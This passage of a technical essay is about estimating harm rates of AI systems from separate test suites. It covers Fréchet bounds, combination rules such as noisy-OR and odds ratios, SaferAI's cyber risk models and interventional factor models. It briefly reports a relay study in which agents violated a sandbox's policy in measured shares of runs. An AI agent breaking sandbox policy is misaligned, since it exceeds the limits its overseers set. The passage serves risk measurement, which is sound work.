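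Whether independence is a safe assumption depends on which failure matters. If the system needs every layer to work, overlapping failures make it less likely that any layer fails, so assuming independence tends to overstate the risk. If the layers are backups for one another, harm occurs only when all of them fail. Without assuming independence, the probability of that is between 0% and 5%, the failure rate of the best layer. Assuming independence gives 0.04%, which could understate the risk by a factor of up to 125.

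Failures can overlap heavily. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran two copies of one language model in a handoff on 6,000 tasks. The copies failed on 39.4% and 37.2% of the tasks. Both failed on 36.3%, close to the Fréchet upper limit of 37.2% and far above the 14.6% expected under independence.

These bounds don't apply to the assistant's cells. The formula requires events that can happen on the same request, but the rates of 2%, 0.4% and 0.3% come from three separate sets of requests. Using them in the formula would give an unjustified upper limit of 0.3% for the rate in cell 111.

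### How measured co-failures narrow the range

Testers who run the components on the same tasks can also count how often two fail together. In the care-home example, Bensalem and colleagues assume that each pair of layers fails together on 2% of tasks. Adding the three separate failure rates counts every task with two failures twice, so the overlaps have to come off. If t is the share of tasks on which all three fail,

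P(at least one fails) = 23% − 6% + t,

and all three succeed on 83% − t. Since t can't be larger than the 2% for any pair, the range shrinks from 77–90% to 81–83%.

The paper adds all three pairwise co-failure rates to the 77% and wrongly presents the result, 83%, as a lower bound. By the formula, 83% is an upper bound, which the system reaches only if the three layers never all fail together. The paper's own exact calculation, with t at 0.4%, gives 82.6%, which is below 83%. A valid lower bound for three layers adds only the two largest pairwise rates, which gives 81%.

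The paper repeats the error when it varies the co-failure rate. At 3% per pair it reports a lower bound of 86%, which is higher than any system with these rates can achieve. The user layer fails on only 5% of tasks, so its two overlaps of 3% each must share at least 1% of tasks. That makes t at least 1%, and the true range is 83% to 85%.

The paper's illustrative figures are also inconsistent with one another. Its second exact calculation multiplies the success rates of the layers, each given that the earlier ones succeeded, and gets 85.7%. This differs from the first exact result, which it should match, because the assumed conditional rates can't occur together with the assumed co-failures.

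With more components, a linear program can find the range. Bhardwaj and colleagues assign an unknown probability to each possible pattern of successes and failures (16 for four components). The program then finds the narrowest range the measurements allow by computing the lowest and highest chance of complete success among all the probabilities that reproduce the measured rates.

They applied this to four workers, all running the same model, on 717 tasks. All four succeeded on 53.3% of the tasks. The separate and pairwise rates put that figure between 50.8% and 55.7%, and adding the rates for groups of three narrowed the range to 52.7% to 53.4%. These ranges treat the measured rates as exact. The guaranteed minimum was only 24.6% using pairs and 41.2% using groups of three when allowing for sampling error at 95% confidence.

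Filling the remaining gap with a fitted model of how failures depend on one another can give a wrong estimate. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe two systems of three components in which each component succeeds 60% of the time and each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. All three succeed together 39.2% of the time in the first system and 33.0% in the second. A standard model fitted to the separate and pairwise rates gives 39.2% for both. For the second system, the model's 95% lower confidence bound was above the true 33.0% in 64% of simulations with 250 tasks each and in 99% of those with 2,000. The error became more frequent because the additional data narrowed the model's uncertainty around the wrong estimate.

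### Shared state in a relay of two agents

Components often fail together because something they share, such as a hard task or a common workspace, affects them all. Recording that shared state can narrow the range even when nobody has linked the components' results.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AGENT-RISK* with a relay. One agent worked on a task for up to seven steps, and a second agent, with no memory of the first one's reasoning, continued in the same workspace for up to eight. Across 1,600 relays, the first agent violated the sandbox's policy in 16.9% and the second in 11.5%. If the violations were independent, both agents would have violated it in about 2% of relays. Both did so in 8.5%, more than four times as many.

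From the separate logs alone, the joint rate could have been anywhere from 0% to 11.5%. When the logs also recorded the task's risk class, the range narrowed to between 3.1% and 11.5%. Adding flags for external writes raised the lower limit to 4.1%.

Separating tasks by risk class can raise the lower limit on how often both agents violate the policy. Suppose a quarter of tasks are risky, each agent violates the policy on 60% of those, and neither does on the rest. Each agent's overall rate is 15%, so without the risk class the lower limit is zero. Among risky tasks, two rates of 60% must overlap on at least 20%, so both agents violate the policy on at least 5% of all tasks. This method applies the Fréchet bounds within each class and averages them, weighted by each class's share of tasks.

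Zhao and colleagues prove that such logs cannot give a narrower range unless the analyst assumes something about how the agents' failures depend on each other within a class. If the analyst assumes that the failures are independent within each class, the logs determine the joint rate, which in the simple case would be a quarter of 60% × 60%, or 9%. Records that link both agents' results for the same task determine it without that assumption. In the relay, starting the second agent from a saved copy of the workspace the first had left and matching the results by task gave a joint rate of 8.4% to 8.5%.

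The same proposition gives the conditions for predicting a component's failure rate in a combined system from tests of the component alone. The analyst must know how often each shared state occurs in the combined system. The component must behave the same way in a given state whether it is alone or combined, and the separate tests must have covered every state that occurs in combination. If the tests missed some of those states, and nothing else limits how the component behaves in them, its failure rate in the combined system is known only to within a range as wide as the probability of the missed states. Likewise, the assistant's deployment rate was known only to within a range as wide as the probability of the untested cells.

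The relay shows that separate tests can give the wrong failure rate when they leave out the shared state. The second agent violated the policy in 11.5% of relay runs. When tested separately, it did so in 17.8% of runs from a clean workspace and about 11.8% from the first agent's saved workspace. The clean-start test overstated the risk here, but in other cases such a test could understate it.

Zhao and colleagues also show that separate logs can never be used to test whether failures are independent within a class. For any set of separate results, some system with independent failures would produce exactly those results, and usually many systems with dependent failures would too.

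## How single-factor effects are assumed to combine

The three one-factor suites are consistent with any failure rate in cell 111, from 0% to 100%, so the developer needs a combination rule to get a single figure. From the same four measurements, two common rules give about 2.5%, and two others give 20% and 24%.

### Four rules applied to the same measurements

The simplest rule adds *excess rates*. A factor's excess rate is the amount by which it raises the rate above baseline, which is 1.9 percentage points for malicious intent (2% − 0.1%), 0.3 for the sensitive domain and 0.2 for tools. With all three present,

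rate in 111 = 0.1% + 1.9% + 0.3% + 0.2% = 2.5%.

Another rule multiplies *rate ratios*. Malicious intent alone makes harmful outputs 20 times as common as at baseline, the sensitive domain 4 times and tools 3 times, so

rate in 111 = 0.1% × 20 × 4 × 3 = 24%.

Nothing keeps this result below 100%. If the baseline rate were 1% and the ratios were the same, the rule would predict 240%.

Multiplying *odds ratios* avoids that problem. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), so a rate of 2% corresponds to odds of 0.0204. Baseline odds are 0.001001, and the three factors multiply them by 20.39, 4.01 and 3.01. This gives

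odds in 111 = 0.001001 × 20.39 × 4.01 × 3.01 = 0.246

rate in 111 = 0.246 / 1.246 = about 20%.

A logistic regression without interaction terms combines effects by multiplying odds, because it adds the effects on the logit scale. Analysts often choose logistic regression because it keeps probabilities between 0 and 1, and they may not notice that they have also chosen a combination rule.

The *noisy-OR* rule treats each factor as a separate cause that sometimes produces harm. An output is harmless only if none of the causes produces harm, so

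rate = 1 − (1 − q₀) × (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × (1 − q₃).

Each q is the chance that one cause produces harm by itself. The first, q₀, is called the *leak* and covers everything the model leaves out. For the assistant, it is the baseline rate, 0.1%. The 2% measured for malicious intent includes the leak, and removing it leaves 1.90%. The same correction gives 0.30% for the sensitive domain and 0.20% for tools. The rate in 111 is then 1 − 0.999 × 0.981 × 0.997 × 0.998, or 2.5%.

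| Untested cell | Adding | Noisy-OR | Odds ratios | Rate ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 7.6% | 8% |
| 101 | 2.2% | 2.2% | 5.8% | 6% |
| 011 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 111 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 20% | 24% |

The range from 2.5% to 24% is not a bound, and the true rate in 111 could lie well outside it.

### Why the rules fall into two groups

Adding and noisy-OR suit factors that can each cause harm without the others. A malicious user might extract forbidden instructions, a sensitive question might draw dangerous medical advice, and an assistant with tools might delete someone's files. When all three conditions are present, any of these harms can occur, and none makes another more likely. Noisy-OR gives a lower total than adding because an output that is harmful in two ways is counted only once. The difference is tiny when harm is rare and grows as harm becomes more common.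 Two causes that each produce harm 60% of the time give 120% by adding and 84% by noisy-OR.

Multiplying single-factor effects is appropriate when harm requires several things to go wrong on the same request. Suppose an output is harmful only if the assistant goes along with a risky request, the answer contains dangerous detail, and the result is complete enough to use. At baseline, these steps might have probabilities of 4%, 10% and 25%, which multiply to 0.1%. If malicious intent raises the first to 80%, the sensitive domain raises the second to 40%, and tools raise the third to 75%, the single-factor rates are 2%, 0.4% and 0.3%, matching the measured rates. These rates are low because each factor changes only one step and leaves the other two at their baseline probabilities. With all three factors present, the rate is 80% × 40% × 75%, or 24%.

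The odds rule is not based on an equally simple mechanism. It gives nearly the same predictions as the rate-ratio rule when harm is rare, but its predictions level off as rates approach 100%.

For two factors with rate ratios r and s, the gap between multiplying and adding is

baseline rate × (r − 1) × (s − 1).

For intent and domain, the gap is 0.1% × 19 × 3, or 5.7 percentage points, the difference between 8% and 2.3% in the table. The gap is zero only if one of the factors has no effect, so two factors that both matter must interact under at least one of these rules. If the developer ran cell 110 and found a rate of 5%, an analyst who adds the effects would report that intent and domain make each other worse, while one who multiplies them would report that they partly cancel out. An edge in a dependency graph allows two factors to interact, but it is likewise hard to interpret until the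 developer states which rule applies.

The rate-ratio rule is also very sensitive to the baseline measurement. Written in terms of the measured rates, its prediction is

h(100) × h(010) × h(001) / h(000)²,

so any error in the baseline rate counts twice. Suppose 10,000 baseline runs produced ten harmful outputs. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. Even if the other three rates were exact, the prediction for cell 111 could then be anything from 96% down to about 7%. Under the adding rule it would stay between 2.3% and 2.6%.

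The effect of this choice on the deployment rate depends on usage. With the independent usage shares assumed earlier, adding gives a deployment rate of 0.17% and multiplying rate ratios gives 0.19%. With clustered usage, where cell 111 gets 0.3% of traffic, adding gives 75 harmful outputs per million requests from that cell alone, while multiplying gives 720, close to the roughly 750 from the baseline cell.

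### When a chain of probabilities assumes independence

Risk assessors often split a harmful event into stages:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success given attempt) × P(harm given success).

This is the *chain rule* of probability, and it is exact when harm can happen only after a successful attempt. If 500 of 10,000 requests are attempts at misuse, 50 of those succeed and 10 of the successes cause harm, the proportions are 5%, 10% and 20%, and their product is the overall rate of 0.1%. The rule holds however the stages depend on one another, because each proportion covers only the cases that got through the previous stage.

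An assessor assumes independence when taking one of the proportions from a different setting. Suppose the developer wants the rate in cell 101 (malicious intent, general domain, tools) and uses the three steps from the previous example. In the intent suite, the assistant complied with 80% of malicious requests, and 10% of those answers contained dangerous detail. In the tool suite, 75% of such answers were complete enough to use. Multiplying the three proportions gives 6%, the same result as the rate-ratio rule.

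But the 75% came from benign users, and the chain rule requires the figure for malicious users with tools who have already got a detailed answer. If those users had to disguise their requests to get a detailed answer, their answers might be less complete. Replacing the 75% with 30% would lower the rate to 2.4%. Tools might also help the assistant look up missing detail for a malicious user. If that raised the middle step from 10% to 30%, with the 75% unchanged, the rate would be 18%.

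*R-BED*, a proposed procedure for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, deals with this problem by conditioning every factor on the exact system in use. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, defines a *configured system*, A, as a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and operating context. For harm that follows from a technical failure, the expected loss per request is

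E[loss | A] = P(failure | A) × P(harm | failure, A) × E[severity | harm, failure, A],

where E stands for an average. An earlier formula, by Srivastava and Sah, used A for the level of automation and included it only in the middle term. That amounted to assuming that a system fails equally often, and causes equally severe harm, however much of the work it automates. With A in every term, the formula holds by definition.

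However, this approach cannot predict anything about an untested configuration. Giving the assistant tools creates a new A, and the developer then needs fresh evidence for all three terms. Srivastava reduces this burden with a register in which each piece of evidence lists the components it depends on and how critical each one is. By default, after a major change to a component, evidence becomes invalid if the dependency is critical and needs a new test if it is only relevant. Evidence that lists other components but not the changed one remains valid. Leaving a component off the list therefore assumes that the evidence doesn't depend on it, and if that assumption is wrong, outdated evidence would remain in use. To guard against blank lists, the register requires a new test for evidence with no listed dependencies after any change larger than a patch. *R-BED* has not been validated empirically,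 and its main worked example, an agent that issues refunds, is synthetic.

Malicious use has its own formula in *R-BED*:

E[loss from misuse | A] = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt, controls) × E[severity | success].

The attempt and severity terms here do not include A, although Srivastava notes that the number of attempts depends on the system and its controls. A developer who counted attempts on a version without tools, then multiplied that count by the success rate with tools, would understate the risk if the tools attracted more attackers.

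### Cyber risk models built from benchmark scores

The most detailed attempt to build such chains for AI misuse comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the general method, and Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine types of cyberattack. Each model calculates

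expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success.

The probability of success is itself modelled as a chain of steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics such as gaining initial access or moving through a network. The researchers first estimated every quantity for attackers without useful AI, mostly from historical data. They then asked experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular task from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, or BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities.

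Nine cybersecurity experts gave these estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. Each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates, one for each of ten quantities at each of five levels of AI ability, and then revise them after a group discussion. For the other eight scenarios, a language model playing five different experts supplied the estimates.

The results go into a *Bayesian network*, a graph in which arrows run from each variable to the variables that directly depend on it. Every variable has a probability for each combination of values of the variables that point to it. A network still needs a combination rule. If intent, domain and tools all point to "harmful output", the network needs eight probabilities, one per cell, and the developer has measured only four. Noisy-OR calculates the other four from those. Murray and colleagues use a version of noisy-OR for steps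 that an attacker can achieve in several ways, such as getting in by deceiving an employee or exploiting a software flaw. They set the leak to zero for simplicity, but acknowledge that their models may not include every path to success.

For steps that are all necessary, Barrett and colleagues start from the exact chain rule, in which the probability of each step is conditional on all the earlier ones:

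P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × …

They then ask experts to estimate the probability of each step given only the step just before it and the benchmark score. They argue that this gives the same overall probability, because an attack that fails at any step fails altogether.

Conditioning each step only on the one before it does not, in general, give the right probability for the whole attack. Suppose half of attackers are skilled. Skilled attackers always succeed at steps 1 and 3, unskilled attackers never do, and everyone has a 50% chance at step 2. A quarter of attacks succeed. But success at step 2 is unrelated to skill, so the probability of step 3 given step 2 is 50%, and the shortcut gives 50% × 50% × 50%, or 12.5%. The shortcut would be exact if attackers could reach each step only by succeeding at all the earlier ones, but Barrett and colleagues say that the order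 of steps in the calculation need not match the order in the attack. An expert who imagines an attack that has gone well so far may still give the right conditional probability, but another expert could read the same question differently.

Conditioning on the benchmark score accounts for one common cause, the AI system's ability, but attackers' skill and targets' defences can still vary within a scenario and affect several steps at once. Each quantity also depends on only one of the two benchmarks. Using both, with five levels each, would require estimates for 25 combinations.

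### Criticisms of the cyber models and the replies

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent, an assumption they call "rarely justified". They point out that five parameters have ten pairs that could be correlated, and ten parameters have 45.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified the dependence between quantities to keep the calculations manageable. They note, for example, that more attackers would probably try an attack that succeeds more often, but their models do not measure how these two quantities vary together. Suppose that either 100 groups attack and 10% succeed, or 300 groups attack and 30% succeed, with equal probability. The expected number of successful attacks is 50, the average of 10 and 90. Multiplying the average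 number of groups, 200, by the average success rate, 20%, gives only 40.

A modeller can represent such links by adding the shared cause, such as attacker skill, as a variable that points to both quantities. If the cause is unknown, the modeller can instead use a *copula*, a formula that joins separate probability distributions with a chosen strength of dependence. Murray and colleagues left copulas out of the cyber models for simplicity. Including them would mean also asking experts for correlations, up to 45 for the ransomware model, and badly estimated correlations might not improve the result.

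*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which also recommends Bayesian networks, cautions that steps with only two outcomes can miss partial successes and interactions. Barrett and colleagues agree. For example, an attacker who breaks in but leaves traces counts as fully successful at that step, even though the traces make later detection more likely. They use two outcomes to keep the number of estimates small and reduce overfitting, and propose modelling partial success in future work. They also hold defences fixed while attackers' AI improves. They expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, and say the models could be extended to include the defenders' response.

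It is also unclear whether splitting an attack into steps gives better estimates than asking experts about the whole attack. Murray and colleagues see advantages in both. Questions about single steps are easier to answer and show which step limits the attack. But an expert who judges a whole attack can draw on experience that no list of steps captures. Experts who estimate separate steps may also each picture a different attack, so that the product of their estimates describes none of them. As a compromise, Murray and colleagues stop splitting when it would add more error than it removes, for example when data exist for a step as a whole. They report no comparison of the two approaches against known outcomes.

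The reported checks test individual numbers more than how they combine. Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. Barrett and colleagues compared the language model with the human experts on the ransomware scenario. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but some of its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. After multiplication, the model's and the experts' estimates of how much AI increases total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The researchers describe their results as illustrative and advise against using them directly for decisions.

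A more basic objection is that AI systems do not have parts with stable failure rates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, contrast them with a power grid, where engineers can combine the known failure rates of generators, lines and transformers. They recommend coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise probabilities. Such bands seem sensible for cell 111 too, since the choice of combination rule alone changes the prediction almost tenfold.

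### Multiplying published risk ratios

Published results often invite readers to multiply ratios that come from separate comparisons. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *HEV Generative Sandbox*, a study presented at the AI conference AAAI, tested seven older language models on nearly 6,000 generated questions in six domains. They also simulated four types of user, from a security-conscious one to an adversarial one who uses jailbreak prompts. The paper's introduction reports 2.97 times more risk in legal contexts than in encyclopedic ones, and 4.3 times more with adversarial users than with security-conscious ones. (The results section gives the legal ratio as 3.13, which matches the reported rates of 28.2% and 9.0%.)

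The ratios for legal contexts (2.97) and adversarial users (4.3) have different baselines, so they can't be multiplied to conclude that adversarial users in legal contexts are about 13 times as risky. Multiplying them also assumes that adversarial prompts raise the rate by the same factor in every domain. The legal ratio comes from standard users, who send ordinary questions, while the adversarial ratio is relative to security-conscious users, whose prompts encourage safe answers. Applying 4.3 to the legal rate of 28.2% gives an impossible 121%. Relative to standard users, adversarial prompts raise the average rate from 16.6% to 55.0%, a factor of 3.3, and the predicted legal rate for adversarial users is about 93%.

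The paper does not report rates for each combination of domain and user type, which are needed to test this prediction. One table gives rates by domain for standard users only, and another gives rates by user type averaged over domains. Together, the two tables are enough to rule out a constant rate ratio for some models. GPT-4's average unsafe rate was 14.3% with standard users and 60.1% with adversarial ones, 4.2 times as high. Its rate in law with standard users was 27.5%. If the adversarial tests used the same mix of domains, a constant ratio would put its rate in law with adversarial users at 116%. The same calculation also gives rates above 100% for DeepSeek and Zhipu.

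The other three rules give possible rates. If each is fitted so that GPT-4 averages 60.1% over the six domains, its predicted rate in law with adversarial users is about 66% by noisy-OR, 73% by adding and 80% by odds ratios. Adding now gives a visibly higher rate than noisy-OR because harm is common. Liu and colleagues could show which rule comes closest by publishing the rates for each combination of domain and user type.

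## Using a dependency graph to find which untested combinations can be predicted

The odds rule gave 20% for cell 111, assuming that none of the assistant's three factors changes the effect of another. If the developer doubts this only for intent and domain, they can keep the assumption for tools. The developer can then use a dependency graph to work out which cells still need testing and which can be predicted from the rest.

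### The interventional factor model

Bravo-Hermsdorff, Watson and colleagues (2023) developed a general method for this in *Intervention Generalization*. They mainly had biology in mind, where a laboratory may switch off several genes one at a time and then want to know what happens when two are off together.

Their *interventional factor model* relates the settings an experimenter chooses to what the experimenter then observes. For the assistant, the settings are the levels u, d and c of the three factors. The observation, x, is whatever the developer records about an output, which could be a single grade (harmful or not) or something more detailed. The model assumes that the probability of x is proportional to a product of terms, each of which depends on only some of the settings. For example,

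P(x; u, d, c) ∝ f₁(x; u, d) × f₂(x; d, c).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so after multiplying the terms, the analyst rescales the results to make the probabilities add up to 1. The only assumption is about which settings share a term. The functions f₁ and f₂ can take any positive values, and the analyst doesn't need to know them in advance.

The dependency graph has an edge between two factors if they share a term. In this example, intent shares a term with domain, and domain shares one with tools, so the graph is the chain U–D–C. An edge allows an interaction without assuming there is one. The missing edge between intent and tools means we assume that they don't change each other's effects once the domain is fixed. Omitting a necessary edge can therefore make the model wrong, while adding an unnecessary one only means running more tests.

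When x is a single yes-or-no grade, dividing the probability of harm by the probability of no harm cancels the rescaling. If the graph has no edges, what remains is

odds of harm = baseline odds × effect of u × effect of d × effect of c.

This is logistic regression without interaction terms. *Loglinear and Logit Models for Contingency Tables*, a statistics text, notes the same equivalence for certain models of this multiplicative kind when one variable is the outcome. An edge between U and D adds an interaction term:

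logit(rate) = β₀ + β₁u + β₂d + β₃c + β₄ud.

So the factor model has a built-in rule for combining effects. Kekić and colleagues discuss the factor-graph approach as related work, but their theorem adds effects, and the two assumptions are not interchangeable. If the assistant's excess rates were additive, giving 2.5% in cell 111, every pair of factors would interact on the odds scale, and a graph with no edges would be badly wrong.

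### Which cells the developer has to test

Call the factors that share a term a *group*. The chain has two groups, {U, D} and {D, C}. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues prove that an experimenter can work out the distribution of x in every cell if

- the tested cells include every combination of levels within each group, with all factors outside the group at baseline, and
- the same observations are possible in every cell.

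The theorem applies when the graph is *decomposable*, meaning it can be split repeatedly into overlapping parts until every factor in a part has an edge to every other factor in that part. An equivalent test, given in University of Oxford lecture notes on graphical models, is that every loop of four or more factors must have an edge between two factors that are not neighbours on the loop. A chain passes this test because it has no loops, but four factors joined in a square with no diagonal do not.

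The fully connected groups of factors in a decomposable graph form a *junction tree*, in which any factor that two groups share also belongs to every group on the path between them. For the chain, the tree joins {U, D} to {D, C}, which share D. University of Oxford's *Junction Trees and Message Passing* uses such trees to reduce the amount of arithmetic, by calculating within one small group at a time and passing the result to the next. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues use the same structure to reduce the number of experiments needed.

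Every edge in the graph requires at least one joint test, meaning a tested cell with both of the edge's factors away from baseline. One-factor suites never contain such a cell, so they can identify all the other cells only if the graph has no edges. With a single edge between intent and domain, for example, the four measured rates would still give 5.8% for cell 101 and 1.2% for cell 011, but they would not constrain 110 or 111.

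With a yes-or-no grade, the second condition means that no cell can have a rate of exactly 0% or 100%. It matters most when harm is rare. Suppose a hard-coded filter blocked every sensitive request from ordinary users but didn't recognise disguised malicious ones. The odds of harm in cell 010 would be zero, and any formula that divides by them would fail. A suite that records no harmful outputs causes a similar problem, because the true rate could be 0.3% or 0.003%, and the predicted odds would differ about a hundredfold between the two.

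### Predicting cell 111 from a chain

Suppose the developer thinks the domain may change the effects of both intent and tools, but that intent and tools don't affect each other within a domain. The graph is then the chain U–D–C. The group {U, D} requires cells 000, 100, 010 and 110, and the group {D, C} requires 000, 010, 001 and 011. Together they require six different cells, and the one-factor suites have already covered four of them.

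The developer runs the other two and finds that 15% of outputs are harmful in cell 110 and 1.2% in cell 011. In the sensitive domain without tools, malicious intent thus raises the rate from 0.4% to 15%, which multiplies the odds by about 44. Because the chain has no edge between intent and tools, malicious intent must also multiply the odds by 44 when tools are available. The odds in cell 011 are 0.01215, and 44 times that is 0.534, or a rate of about 35%. As a formula,

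odds(111) = odds(110) × odds(011) / odds(010).

The edgeless graph predicted 20%. Almost all of the increase comes from cell 110, where the edgeless graph predicted 7.6% and the test measured 15%. Cell 011 measured 1.2%, as expected, so allowing domain and tools to interact made hardly any difference. The chain still predicts 5.8% for cell 101, because the domain there is at its ordinary level and neither joint test affects the prediction.

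In larger graphs, the same step repeats. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues call a ratio such as the 44 a *message*. Each group in the junction tree passes a message to its neighbour, which combines it with its own measurements and passes on the result. They work through an example with eight two-level factors and seven pairs that may interact, arranged as a branching tree. The method predicts the cell in which all eight factors are away from baseline, using tests in which at most two are. The theorem requires testing 16 of the 256 cells.

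These predictions are exact only with unlimited data. If the developer had run each of the three cells in the formula 1,000 times, cell 010 would have produced about four harmful outputs, and a rough 95% range for cell 111 would be 14% to 63%. With 10,000 runs each, the range would be 27% to 43%. Most of the uncertainty comes from cell 010, where failures are rarest, so extra runs there would narrow the range more than extra runs in cell 110.

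### When every pair may interact

If the developer can't rule out an interaction between intent and tools either, the graph becomes a triangle. A triangle is ambiguous, because it could stand for one term that contains all three factors or for three terms with two factors each. With a single three-way term, cell 111 could have any rate and the developer would simply have to test it. With three two-way terms, the other seven cells are enough:

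odds(111) = odds(110) × odds(101) × odds(011) × odds(000) / (odds(100) × odds(010) × odds(001)).

Two-way terms allow every pair of factors to interact but require each pair's interaction to be the same at both levels of the third factor. For example, malicious intent and a sensitive domain might amplify each other's effect on failure, but they would have to do so equally with and without tools. The University of Toronto's *Loglinear Models* similarly describes the corresponding model for a three-variable table as one where the relationship between any two variables is the same for all values of the third.

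The developer still needs a rate for cell 101 to use this formula. If the measured rate were 5.8%, as the chain predicts, the prediction for cell 111 would stay at 35%. If it were 10%, the prediction would rise to 49%.

A junction tree cannot produce this formula, because the three pairs can't be arranged in one. Whichever pair is in the middle lacks the factor that the other two share. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues give a second, algebraic method. It represents each term, at each combination of its settings, as an unknown symbol, so every cell is a product of symbols. The analyst looks for powers of the measured cells that multiply to give the target cell, with every other symbol cancelling. In the triangle formula, the powers are +1 for the four cells in the numerator and −1 for the three in the denominator. A computer can find the powers by solving a set of linear equations, even for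 large graphs. If the equations have no solution, no product of powers of the measured cells gives the target, apart from special coincidences.

The algebraic method can also require fewer tests than a junction tree when a graph is not decomposable. To use a junction tree on a square of four factors, the developer would first have to add a diagonal edge, which creates two groups of three factors and requires testing 12 of the 16 cells. The algebraic method requires only nine: the baseline, the four single changes and the four pairs joined by an edge.

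### How many cells each graph requires

When every factor has two levels, the number of cells needed is the number of distinct sets of factors contained in at least one group, including the empty set, which is the baseline. The table below is for ten factors, and its last column assumes 610 runs per cell, as in the earlier estimate for testing every combination.

| Interactions allowed | Cells to test | Runs |
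|---|---|---|
| none | 11 | 6,710 |
| neighbours in a chain | 20 | 12,200 |
| every pair, but no three-way terms | 56 | 34,160 |
| all | 1,024 | 624,640 |

Even if every pair of factors may interact, 968 cells can still be predicted. A few large groups of factors require more tests than many small ones, because each factor added to a group doubles its number of cells. Factors with many levels also require more tests. Anthropic's single-turn tests would need to cover all 112 combinations of policy area and language if the two may interact, but only 22 if they don't.

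The tested cells do not have to be the baseline and its neighbours. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) studies the factorisation without edges and identifies exactly which new combinations can be predicted from a given set of tested ones. Each combination is written as a list of zeros and ones that marks its levels. A new combination can be predicted if its list is a weighted sum of the tested lists, with weights that add up to 1 and may be negative. For instance, 110 equals 100 plus 010 minus 000. The combinations that meet this condition form the *discrete affine hull*, and the paper proves that no method can predict combinations outside it without further assumptions.

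Under the edgeless graph, this means that the four cells 000, 011, 101 and 110, which cover every pair of levels, would be as sufficient as the one-factor suites:

odds(111) = √(odds(011) × odds(101) × odds(110) / odds(000)).

They may also be a better choice because harm is more common in three of them, so the developer would need fewer runs to measure it. The cells 000, 110, 001 and 111 would be a poor choice because intent and domain always change together in them. No amount of data from these cells could separate the two effects, so cell 100 would remain unknown.

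Testers who can't plan which combinations to test may still have enough by chance. Mahajan and colleagues show that, for m factors with d levels each, 2c(md + d log d) randomly chosen combinations are enough to reach all the others with probability above 1 − 1/c, if d is large enough. That number grows roughly linearly with the number of factors, while the total number of combinations grows exponentially.

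They also tested the edgeless assumption on real data, though for classifying images and text instead of predicting failure rates. On a dataset of bird pictures, they trained a classifier without one of the four combinations of bird type and background. Averaged over the choice of missing combination, its accuracy on the worst combination was 78.7%, compared with 43.0% for ordinary training. With all four combinations in the training data, it reached 86.0%. The drop was larger on a dataset of sentence pairs, from 74.7% with complete training data to 58.7% without it. The assumption was useful in both cases, but it didn't fully replace the missing data.

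### What is lost when only the final grade is recorded

In the factor model, x can be a detailed record, and the developer can work out harm from that record. If the developer keeps only the final grade, a graph that was correct for the full record may become wrong.

In another example, an assistant's rate of harm depends on two factors, the user's intent and whether tools are available. The assistant produces harm only if it fails to recognise that a request could be misused and is also able to give effective help. It misses possible misuse in 10% of benign requests and 80% of malicious ones, which users disguise. It is able to help with 5% of requests without tools and 60% with them. Intent affects only whether the assistant misses possible misuse, and tools affect only whether it is able to help. These two outcomes are independent, so the rate of harm when the user is malicious and tools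 are available is 80% × 60%, or 48%.

The developer runs the one-factor suites and sorts every output into three kinds. Since the graph has no edges, the prediction for each kind is its share with malicious intent times its share with tools, divided by its share at baseline.

| Output | Baseline | Malicious intent only | Tools only | Predicted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recognises possible misuse | 90% | 20% | 90% | 20% |
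| misses it but can't help | 9.5% | 76% | 4% | 32% |
| harmful | 0.5% | 4% | 6% | 48% |

The prediction is exactly right. If the developer had kept only the final grade, the first two rows would have merged into "harmless", with shares of 99.5%, 96% and 94%. The same calculation then gives 48 for harmful and 90.7 for harmless, and rescaling them to add up to 100% lowers the harmful share from 48% to 35%. The odds formula applied to the rates of harm gives the same result. Merging the rows creates an apparent interaction between intent and tools, although neither changes the other's effect inside the assistant.

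Multiplying rate ratios would have given 48% from the final grades alone, because harm here needs two independent steps. But the developer would not know about those steps without knowing how the assistant works. With the more detailed record, the developer does not need to choose a rule for the final grade.

The record can also be incomplete. The prediction works even though the table never shows whether the assistant could have helped with a request that it recognised as misuse. A grader that separates refusals, harmless compliance and harmful compliance would often be enough, provided that refusing is a good sign that the assistant recognised the misuse. Adding this grader takes little work if the developer has saved the outputs.

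### Tests on biological data

Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues tested their method on two biological systems. The Sachs data contain measurements of 11 proteins and lipids in human cells under chemical treatments, four of which the study used as on-or-off interventions. DREAM is a simulation of ten *E. coli* genes, each of which the experimenter can suppress. The study trained the methods on only the baseline and the single interventions, then tested their predictions for the other 11 combinations in Sachs and all 45 pairs in DREAM.

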